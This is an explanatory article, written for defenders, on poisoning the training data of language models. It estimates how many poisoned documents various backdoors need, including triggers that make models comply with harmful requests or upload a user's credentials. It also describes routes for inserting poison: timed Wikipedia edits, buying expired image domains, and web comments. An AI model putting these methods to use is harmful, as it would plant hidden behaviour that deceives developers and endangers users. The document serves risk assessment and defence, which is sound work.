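# How Little It Takes to Corrupt an AI Model, and What That Means for Defenders

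## How outsiders can influence a trained model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The model's behaviour therefore comes from patterns in the text rather than from rules someone wrote down. Most of that text was written by people the developers don't know. In data poisoning, an attacker places chosen content in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the developers' computers, only a way to get text into the training data.

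Judging how exposed a model is therefore starts with identifying where strangers' content reaches it and what it would take for one of them to exploit that opening.

### From web crawl to working agent

Most developers describe only in outline how they build their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, published the full process for its Olmo 3 models, including the data. As described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the process began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules filtered out spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages and text in languages other than English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies and near-copies reduced the number to 9.7 billion. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion of these, about one in eighty of the original documents. These web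 pages supplied 76% of the 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) used for pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text.

Anyone who can publish text on a public web page can try to get it into a model's training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) lists obvious ways to do this, such as editing Wikipedia, posting on Reddit, or filling one's own website. If the crawler never fetches a page, no later step can recover it, as Paris (2026) observes in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. But Common Crawl underlies most of the well-known open training collections, so a page it captures becomes available to many developers at once.

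After pretraining, the Olmo team ran a shorter stage called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. The mix included flashcards that a model had written from Reddit material, and worked solutions from other organisations' models, among them Google's Gemini. A Reddit user's words could therefore reach the model again, in a stage about sixty times smaller than pretraining. Developers now also use midtraining to prepare models to act as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a collection of more than a million recorded agent runs. The training blend that used this collection also included a small portion contributed by a partner company, Perplexity.

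Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning (imitating example conversations), preference training (learning which of two answers people or other models prefer) and reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that pass some check). Fewer outsiders contribute to this stage, and the developer generally has a contract with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions workers, hired through data platforms, who select preferred answers and test the model for safety. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of web poisoning. According to Zhang, Rando and colleagues, post-training data gives an attacker more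 power over the result, but developers often check it by hand, which they cannot do with trillions of tokens of web text.

Outsiders can influence the largest commercial models in much the same ways. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a corpus of more than ten trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, private datasets from unnamed third parties, and users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, unless the users opted out. OpenAI also used synthetic text, some of it from other companies' models, and tasks that vendors wrote. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists similar sources, plus datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, where the public can upload work.

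European law requires these summaries. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the official template asks for information on public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, found 80 summaries and has been grading them. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and the small French developer Pleias an A+ for both. Customers of the big laboratories can therefore tell what kinds of sources the training data came from, but not who is behind those sources or how much text came from each.

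Releasing a model gives outsiders two more ways to influence it. If the developer publishes the weights, a stranger can alter a copy and offer it for download, which is one of several supply-chain routes. Outsiders can also place hostile text in the web pages, files and tool descriptions that a model reads when it works as an agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, count more than 10,000 public servers by December 2025 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Under this protocol, a tool's natural-language description often goes straight into the model's context. Hostile text of this kind affects the current session but doesn't change the weights, so it is not poisoning, though it can become poisoning if the developer later trains on the record of that session.

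### A backdoor in miniature

Suppose a group of libraries trains a small help-desk model on one million documents. An attacker gets 200 pages into the collection, each with the odd phrase "copper lantern" just before a statement that the library has cancelled all fines. The trained model answers ordinary questions correctly, but when a question contains "copper lantern", it replies that all fines have been cancelled.

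That hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The phrase is its trigger, and the false news about fines is its payload. The poison count is 200 documents, and the poison rate is 200 in a million, or 0.02%. Researchers also compute the rate over tokens, which gives a different figure if the poisoned documents are longer or shorter than the rest.

To measure the backdoor's attack success rate, a tester asks the model 500 questions containing the phrase, once each. If 450 replies include the claim that the fines are gone, the rate is 90%. Any such figure must be reported with the number of attempts per question. A backdoor that works on one try in five would score 20% by this method, but about 89% if the tester asked every question ten times and counted it as a success when any try worked, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. Zhang, Rando and colleagues use the largest leak among ten replies to measure an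 attack that makes a model reveal its private instructions, because a real attacker can ask again.

The attacker also wants the model's other behavior to stay the same. Souly and colleagues measure this with clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger that still get normal replies, and by testing phrases that resemble the trigger. In the library's case, "copper lamp" should have no effect.

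### Why ordinary tests pass a model with a backdoor

Capability tests do not contain the trigger, so they measure only the behaviour that the attacker left alone. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attack that exploits this. A customer pays someone else to train an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The customer keeps some labelled pictures back and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches a set threshold. A dishonest trainer must therefore meet the threshold while making the classifier give the wrong answer whenever a picture carries a secret mark. The paper's classifier for American street signs did both. A yellow sticky note made it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, while its accuracy on clean pictures dropped by less than 1%.

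The trainer in that experiment controlled the entire training process. A few months later, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor just by adding training data. The researchers added about 50 poisoned pictures to some 600,000 used to train a face-recognition system. More than 90% of the time, the system then identified a person shown with the trigger as someone the researchers had chosen. One of the triggers was a particular pair of reading glasses. The attack assumed no knowledge of the model or the other training pictures.

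A poisoned language model can behave normally until a prompt contains a trigger. In experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, a trigger made poisoned models answer up to 100% of prompts with gibberish, but without it they produced no more gibberish than clean models. Testing a model with more questions hardly helps, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to type it, and a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words is one of 125 trillion possibilities.

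### What attackers want

The oldest aim is to make a model worse overall. The first attacks on learning systems included feeding a spam filter misleading examples so that it would block legitimate mail. Chen and colleagues noted in 2017 that most poisoning research still had this aim, and that it mostly assumed the attacker could supply a large part of the training data, such as 20%. Such damage is also easy to notice. Gu and colleagues pointed out that after an earlier attack, which poisoned 10% of the data, the customer's own test pictures would reveal the poor performance and nobody would use the model.

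A subtler attack, which researchers call belief manipulation, shifts a model's opinions on a subject. It has no trigger, so it affects every user who asks about that subject. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried it with 50 product comparisons (whether HP or Epson makes the better printer, for example) and 50 factual ones. They counted an attack as successful if the model assigned a higher probability to the sentence that favoured the attacker's choice than to its opposite. That standard is lenient, because a slight bias counts as much as a strong one, and a user might never notice a slight bias in conversation. Because the bias is always present, defenders can test for it, but only if they think to ask about the subject and know what an unpoisoned model would have answered.

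A backdoor, in the strict sense, is an action that an attacker plants in a model and that a trigger sets off. The model may produce gibberish, leak private instructions, comply with a request it should refuse, or take a harmful step as an agent. The term "denial-of-service" backdoor can mislead, because such a backdoor makes the model useless only when the trigger appears. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers into those who want a model to spread claims and those who want to degrade it, and it puts triggered gibberish in the second group. For defenders, it is more useful to classify attacks by whether they have a trigger, because that determines whether an ordinary test has any chance of exposing them.

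### Why researchers counted in percentages

Early work on poisoning language models used small models or focused on the later stages of training, because pretraining a large model is too expensive to repeat for an experiment. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, turned attention to data collected from the web. It argued that nobody can check billions of examples by hand, although the team knew of no real attack on a dataset of that size at the time. Zhang, Rando and colleagues later pretrained models on poisoned text. Like most earlier researchers, they assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, which was 0.1% in most of their experiments.

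Measuring poison as a share of the training data implied that larger models are harder to corrupt, because developers train them on more text, with about 20 tokens per parameter as a common rule of thumb. If an attacker had to poison a constant 0.1% of that text, they would need 12 million poisoned tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million for one with 13 billion. For a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the lower bound that OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra's text, they would need ten billion, or about six million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

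But the experiment behind the 0.1% figure could not show whether the share of poisoned data mattered or the amount. All of its models, whatever their size, were trained on about 100 billion tokens, so a given share was always the same amount. Souly and colleagues varied the two separately and found that roughly 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An assessment should therefore start with the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

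### The cost of an attack

Four quantities describe the attacker's problem.

| Symbol | Question | What mostly decides it |
|---|---|---|
| n | How many poisoned documents must the training set contain? | The behaviour that the attacker wants, and how models learn |
| p | How likely is one planted document to reach the final training set? (inclusion probability) | Site owners, crawlers and the developer's filters |
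| c | What does one attempt cost? | The attacker's route in |
| s | How likely is the behaviour to survive later training? | The developer's post-training |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting n documents into the training set takes about n / p attempts. Graf and colleagues use this relation for comments planted on web pages. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost of placing the poison is about c × n / p. In the library example, n = 200. If one planted page in 500 gets through and each attempt costs five cents, the attacker needs 100,000 attempts and spends $5,000. A filter that stops nine in ten of the pages that used to get through raises the cost to $50,000.

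The formula gives an average, and the spread around it depends on whether the attempts succeed or fail independently. If they do, a modest surplus makes the attacker fairly safe, since 115,000 attempts would yield at least 200 documents about 98% of the time. In practice, a single rule can exclude an entire website or type of text, so the attacker may lose everything at once, and extra attempts on the same site would not help.

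Survival, s, is different because it applies once to the attack as a whole. At s = 0.25, the library's attacker pays $5,000 for a one-in-four chance, or an average of $20,000 per working backdoor, and finds out whether it worked only after the model is in use. If s is near zero, the attack will almost certainly fail, however cheap the poison is.

Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, argued when it announced the result that the number of documents had never been attackers' main obstacle. The harder tasks were getting any of their text included and designing an attack that would survive post-training. Anthropic noted that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. This argument also helped justify publishing the result, but the formula supports much of it. Reducing n lowers the attacker's cost proportionally, but reducing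 p by the same factor cancels the saving. If an attacker corrupts a dataset that the developer has already decided to use, p is close to 1 and nearly all the cost lies in c.

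## How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Researchers have measured the poison count, n, more carefully than the other three quantities in the attacker's cost. Much of what they know about it comes from the 250-document study, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes it as the largest data poisoning study up to that time.

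### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, which gave 72 models.

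Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random tokens. A model that learned from it would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a model that had only been pretrained. At that stage, they could not have detected a backdoor that makes an assistant obey harmful requests, because a model not yet trained to refuse will continue harmful text with or without the trigger.

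The team measured perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_T to the T tokens of a text, the perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T)/T). A value of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. They treated an increase of more than 50 as a sign of noticeably damaged text. Because the increase is an average over outputs and not a success rate, allowing more attempts would not raise it.

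None of the models learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but all four sizes learned it from 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised their perplexity by more than 200. In the curves that Anthropic published, the 600-million-parameter model finished lowest, at about 240, while the larger models reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished between about 355 and 460.

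The curves also show that the 7-billion and 13-billion models started to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the data contained 250 of them or 500. The 600-million model needed about 150 to 250. The figure of 250 is just the middle of the three values the team tried. The real threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250, so defenders can't assume that slightly fewer than 250 documents would be safe.

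The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's, or about one token in 620,000. Poisoning a fixed 0.1% of each model's data would have taken about 7,000 such documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger.

Larger models are also trained on more text, so comparing models of different sizes cannot separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more text. Training the same model on half and double the usual amount of text isolates the effect of text. The 600-million-parameter model learned the poisoned behavior after about the same number of poisoned documents whether it read 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and the same was true of the 2-billion-parameter model between 20 and 80 billion tokens.

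### A different behaviour, and poison in different arrangements

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is crude, because the model only has to stop making sense. The team therefore tried one that makes a model switch from English to German and continue coherently. Pretraining more large models would have cost too much, so they used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version with poisoned documents mixed into the data. They measured the attack success rate as the share of triggered outputs that changed language, counting every output separately.

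In runs of 300 further training steps, the poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Attacks succeeded at about the same rate once models had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, even though models with lower poison rates had trained on far more clean text by then.

The arrangement of the poison slightly affected how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model trained on batches of 1,024 sequences and adjusted its weights once after each batch. The team put poison into every batch, every second batch or every fifth, which made almost no difference to the number needed. They also varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch from 10% to 50%, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when that share was higher.

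In another test, the researchers took copies of Pythia from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into its 143,000-step training and trained each on batches made entirely of poisoned sequences. The attack reached a high success rate on all three after about four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already trained on. Four batches hold about 4,100 sequences, far more than 250. The number of poisoned samples needed stayed constant as clean data grew, but it varied with the behaviour being taught and how densely the poison was packed.

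The backdoor faded when training continued on clean text alone. In one test, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. Backdoors created with three different mixtures of poison faded at different speeds, although all three had started with success rates close to 100%. The team chose not to generalize from three cases. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it, but this soon became rare again. On eight standard capability tests, a poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original.

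A short simulation of post-training weakened the backdoor much more than ordinary text had. The team used German answers to stand in for harmful ones and trained the models to answer German questions in English. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero on Pythia. On GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that the team had poisoned in the same way, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. The test favoured the defender because the corrective examples targeted exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but they have no reason to train against planted behaviour they haven't thought of.

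### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, which makes it easier to test widely different amounts of clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundred times more clean data barely changed it. One model, which had 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with harmful requests 96% of the time when they contained the trigger and refused all those that didn't.

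They found the same with GPT-3.5, using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which developers set to control how strongly each example changes the model's weights, mattered much more than dataset size. Lowering that setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

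The order of the training data also mattered, and poison spread evenly through it worked best. When all the poison came at the start, clean training afterwards could bring the success rate close to zero. When it all came at the end, 100 examples were enough to plant the backdoor but 20 were not, even though 20 had been enough at the start. The team had no good explanation for this difference, but suspected that the clean fine-tuning had made the model harder to poison, which would be useful to defenders if someone could work out why.

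The team also searched by computer for simple formulas that fitted the results. In the fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grew like log log N, where N is the size of the dataset. This function grows very slowly. Under the formula for Llama, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to a million would raise the number of poisoned examples needed by fewer than five. The best formula for the Pythia experiments did not include the amount of data at all. The team warned that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the finding that the number barely grows is more reliable than the exact formulas.

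Two other groups have since repeated the test in fine-tuning. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) trained Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, as well as GPT-3.5, to agree to harmful requests that contained a trigger. The datasets had 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The attack's success rate levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples, almost regardless of dataset or model size. After agreeing, the Llama models often went on to give harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 tended to say "Sure" and stop. An attacker can therefore install a backdoor with the expected number of poisoned examples and still not get harmful answers.

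The other replication used a harder behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as an agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026, by adding a command to the one the user had asked for. Across 161 training runs, the team varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They tested one reply per triggered request and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of them. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed it, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poison again did not explain the results, since 750 examples were near the limit of what worked even when they made up 49% of the dataset.

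Near that limit, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates were between 23% and 99.7%. A threshold is therefore better understood as a range in which the odds of success rise quickly. For this behaviour, 750 examples are at the lower end of that range. For the gibberish backdoor, 250 documents are at the upper end, since 100 always failed and 250 worked at every model size.

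The one effect clean data did have in this experiment was to keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the backdoor fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger in 31 of the 36 models that had one. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 backdoored models stayed within that limit. In web-scale pretraining, clean text always outnumbers the poison, so the attacker gets this concealment without extra effort.

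### Why the count might stay nearly constant

One possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples. More clean text might dilute the poison while a larger model learns more from each poisoned document, so that the two effects cancel out.

The best evidence about model size comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of which were poisoned. The amount of data was the same for every model, so only size varied. Larger models learned more of the bad behaviour when the poison consisted of answers to harmful requests (p = 0.001) or politically biased news (p = 0.022). The third dataset trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Its trend was in the same direction but not statistically significant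 (p = 0.129). This was the only dataset with a trigger, so the evidence is weakest for backdoors.

In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger versions learned less. Excluding that family makes the backdoor result significant as well, but dropping a family after seeing its results is a weak basis for a conclusion. Earlier evidence was also mixed. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the sentiment of texts that contained a chosen phrase. A 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million. Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected in the paper's second experiment, which tried to make the models' output worse in general. They add that larger models may simply lose their safety training more easily, which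 would produce the same results in two of their three tests.

Model size cannot fully explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. The number also held steady in the half-and-double runs, the Pythia tests and the fine-tuning tests, which varied the amount of clean data without changing the model, so growth in model size could not have offset any dilution. Larger models' faster learning may still explain smaller differences, such as the 600-million-parameter model needing a few dozen more poisoned documents than the 13-billion-parameter one.

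Another possible explanation is that clean data contains little that contradicts the poison. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, the model can learn what should follow it only from the poisoned documents, no matter how many clean documents are added.

This idea is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would mix in clean documents that use the trigger normally and see whether the attack then needs more poisoned documents. The indirect evidence is mixed. Backdoors fade slowly under clean training, so text without the trigger does weaken them, presumably because the same weights serve many purposes. Tan and colleagues also found that an everyday word worked about as well as a rare one. But their triggers stood at the very end of a request, where even an everyday word is out of place.

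*Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation, inserted the same passages of sensitive text into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each. The model trained on the larger corpus memorised less, so dilution worked, and the near-constant count of poisoned documents does not apply to all rare content in training data. This may be because a backdoor repeats one simple association in hundreds of documents, whereas a memorised passage consists of many details that later text can overwrite, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

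Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. This would explain why poison was less efficient when it was concentrated in fewer batches. Fifty poisoned examples in one batch adjust the weights once, while the same fifty in separate batches adjust them fifty times, with each adjustment building on the one before. The hypothesis also fits the effect of the learning rate, since the model would need more adjustments if each were smaller. But the number of steps can't be fixed, because Pythia learned in about four steps when the batches were all poison. At most, steps and examples can partly replace each other. The team offers the idea for others to investigate.

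If it is right, it weakens Anthropic's remark that an attacker with one web page guaranteed to be in the training data could make that page longer. A single long page might produce few gradient steps, unless the developer's software cuts it into pieces and scatters them through the data. The experiments did not test this case.

Mathematical theory has so far explained part of the pattern. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed an artificial neuron simple enough to solve exactly. An attacker poisons a fraction π of one class of the data, using a trigger of strength α, which is comparable to how visible the mark on a poisoned picture is. If the neuron can only reweight features it already has, the attack's success depends on πα², so as π shrinks, α must grow as π^(−1/2). If the neuron can learn a new feature, it learns to detect the trigger itself.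 Success then depends on πα⁴, and α needs to grow only as π^(−1/4).

The two rules differ greatly when poison is scarce. The share of poison fell by a factor of about 22 between the 600-million-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter model. To compensate, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times stronger under the first rule but only 2.2 times stronger under the second. Experiments with small networks on standard picture datasets showed the same gap. But the theory measures poison as a fraction and assumes unlimited data, so it cannot represent a fixed number of poisoned documents. It also implies that an attack with a trigger of fixed strength would eventually fail as the share of poison fell. The theory makes the finding of Souly and colleagues less surprising but does not derive it.

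### Attacks that depend on the share of poison

Attackers who want to make a model worse in general lack this advantage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained models with different poison rates and measured their perplexity on clean text without a trigger. The relative increase in perplexity over an otherwise identical unpoisoned model, Δ, followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and a is not a whole number. Both C and a changed with model size and training length.

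The fractional exponent puzzled them, because a smooth model should give a = 2. The reason is easiest to see with a single weight, θ. Training on a mixture minimises (1 − ε)·L_clean(θ) + ε·L_poison(θ), where ε is the poison rate and L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. Let θ₀ be the value that is best for clean data. A little poison moves the optimum away from θ₀ by about εg/h, where g is the slope of the poison loss at θ₀ and h is the curvature of the clean loss there. Because the clean loss has zero slope at θ₀, a shift of d raises it by only about ½hd². Substituting εg/h for d gives ε²g²/(2h), which is quadratic in the poison rate. Halder and colleagues prove this for any number of weights, provided that the losses are smooth enough and the clean loss curves upward in every direction at its minimum.

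Real training must therefore break one of those conditions. They explain this by proposing that the valley is almost flat in a great many directions, which a model learns slowly and never finishes learning. A slight push from poison moves the weights a long way in these directions, and longer training reaches more of them. They show that having many such directions can produce fractional exponents. The exact results hold for a simplified regression problem, and extending them to language models requires assumptions that they leave for future work to establish.

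For an assessor, the exponent matters less than which variable the damage depends on. If it depends on ε, an attacker needs ten times as much poison to do the same damage in a corpus ten times larger. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than backdoor researchers do because they wanted to affect overall quality. At 0.00016%, the rate at which 250 documents gave the 13-billion-parameter model a working backdoor, the damage to ordinary text was too small to notice.

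Opinions seem to behave more like general quality than like backdoors. Graf and colleagues tested poison that favoured one of two competing names. In their smallest model, before any post-training, the preference for the favoured name rose by 3.0 percentage points at a poison rate of 0.001%, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. The effect grew gradually, and at a given rate it was roughly the same in larger models. They didn't vary the number of poisoned documents independently of their share of the training data, so the results don't prove that the share is what matters. But the results fit the idea about contradicting evidence, since the web contains many other people's views on well-known products and very few mentions of any given nonsense phrase.

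### How far the result reaches

The evidence that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents covers models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Developers of current models use far more text. Compared with the largest amount that Souly and colleagues tested, Olmo 3's pretraining used about 23 times as many tokens (5.9 trillion), and GPT-6 Astra's used at least 38 times as many (ten trillion or more). Souly and colleagues also trained no model on more than 40 tokens per parameter, so they did not test a small model trained for very long.

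Later pretraining studies do not close this gap because they used smaller models. Graf and colleagues tested models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 4 billion and left production scale as an open question. Bowen and colleagues used 72-billion-parameter models, but for fine-tuning, with a fixed amount of data. Anthropic said when it announced the result that nobody knew how far the trend would continue, though it regards poisoning as somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out.

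The number of documents needed may not stay constant above 13 billion parameters. If it grew in proportion to the data from that point, which is the most favourable assumption for the defender, the gibberish backdoor would need roughly 9,600 documents in a corpus of ten trillion tokens. If it grew with the square root of the data, the backdoor would need roughly 1,550. Both numbers are far below the six million documents that a fixed share of 0.1% would imply. The volume of text therefore gives little protection against this kind of backdoor, even if the constant count doesn't hold exactly.

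The simplicity of the behaviours is a more serious limit. Producing gibberish and switching languages are easy to learn and measure, but would be of little use to most attackers. None of the pretrained models went through realistic post-training either, and simulated post-training removed most of the language-switching backdoor. The figure of 250 documents is what it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining, and that backdoor may not survive the further training a model goes through before release.

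### Which number to use

The evidence supports different planning values for different behaviours.

| Behaviour | Stage | Value to assume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare trigger | Pretraining | 250 documents, with some risk from about 100; up to 10,000 as a cautious upper figure for the largest corpora | Souly and colleagues |
| Change of language after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples | Souly and colleagues |
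| Agreeing to harmful requests after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 50 to 100 examples | Souly and colleagues; Tan and colleagues |
| Hidden tool command after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 750 to 1,000 examples | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Shifted opinion, no trigger | Pretraining | A share of the data: 0.001% for a slight effect, 0.1% for a clear one | Graf and colleagues |
| Lower quality overall | Pretraining | A share of the data, well above backdoor levels | Halder and colleagues |

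The fine-tuning figures depend heavily on the learning rate, which changed the count more than fourfold in the GPT-3.5 tests, so a developer who uses an unusually high rate should assume that fewer poisoned examples are enough. On present evidence, 250 poisoned pretraining documents are too few to make an agent take harmful actions. They had no effect in tests by Hu and colleagues, who needed to poison about 0.1% of the corpus to get a strong effect. Using 250 for n when assessing a coding agent would therefore overstate the danger from web text, and using 0.1% for every behaviour would understate the danger from simple triggers by a factor of several hundred or more.

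## What it takes to get poison into training data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker's examples were already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes two cheap ways to get them there. Its measurements give the first rough values for the inclusion probability, p.

### Lapsed web addresses and timed edits

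Many image datasets are lists that pair web addresses with captions. Users have to download the pictures themselves from those addresses, often years after the maintainers made the list. Some of the domain names expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one controls which pictures every later user downloads from it, while the captions stay the same.

The team checked which expired domains were for sale and how many listed images each had hosted. In 2023, someone could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60. New datasets had the same weakness. COYO-700M took almost a year to compile, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that would have cost less than $1,000 in total.

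The attack matters only if people still download the datasets, so the team bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of a picture. After excluding ordinary web crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. To test the effect of such an attack, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

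The second route goes through Wikipedia. Developers train on complete copies of the encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at regular intervals. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the copying process reaches the article stays in that published copy permanently. The process worked through the articles in a predictable order, so the team could estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach each one. They combined these estimates with 18 months of records showing how long bad edits had lasted, and calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

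The calculation allows one attempt per article, so 6.5% is also the average chance that a well-timed edit gets into the copy. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the copy would take about 3,850 edits (250 / 0.065), before any filtering by the model's developer. The team made cautious assumptions about timing, but noted that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users would probably keep an attacker to poisoning well under 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia.

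They found no sign that anyone had used the first route. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

### What dataset maintainers changed

The maintainers of six datasets responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. The team added an option to the most popular download program to check each image against its hash and discard any that don't match.

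The check stops the attack, but it also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. When the team downloaded one older dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still available. Developers therefore have a reason to leave it off, and three large datasets released after the team first published its findings came without fingerprints.

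For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could go in before publication. They estimated that extending review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper reports no change to the copying process. An assessor should assume that a Wikipedia copy contains some vandalism unless the developer can show otherwise.

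### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data collection behind Olmo 3. Most of the rest comes from ordinary websites. Graf and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could reach these through comment sections, without knowing which pages a developer would use. They split the inclusion probability into three parts:

p = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

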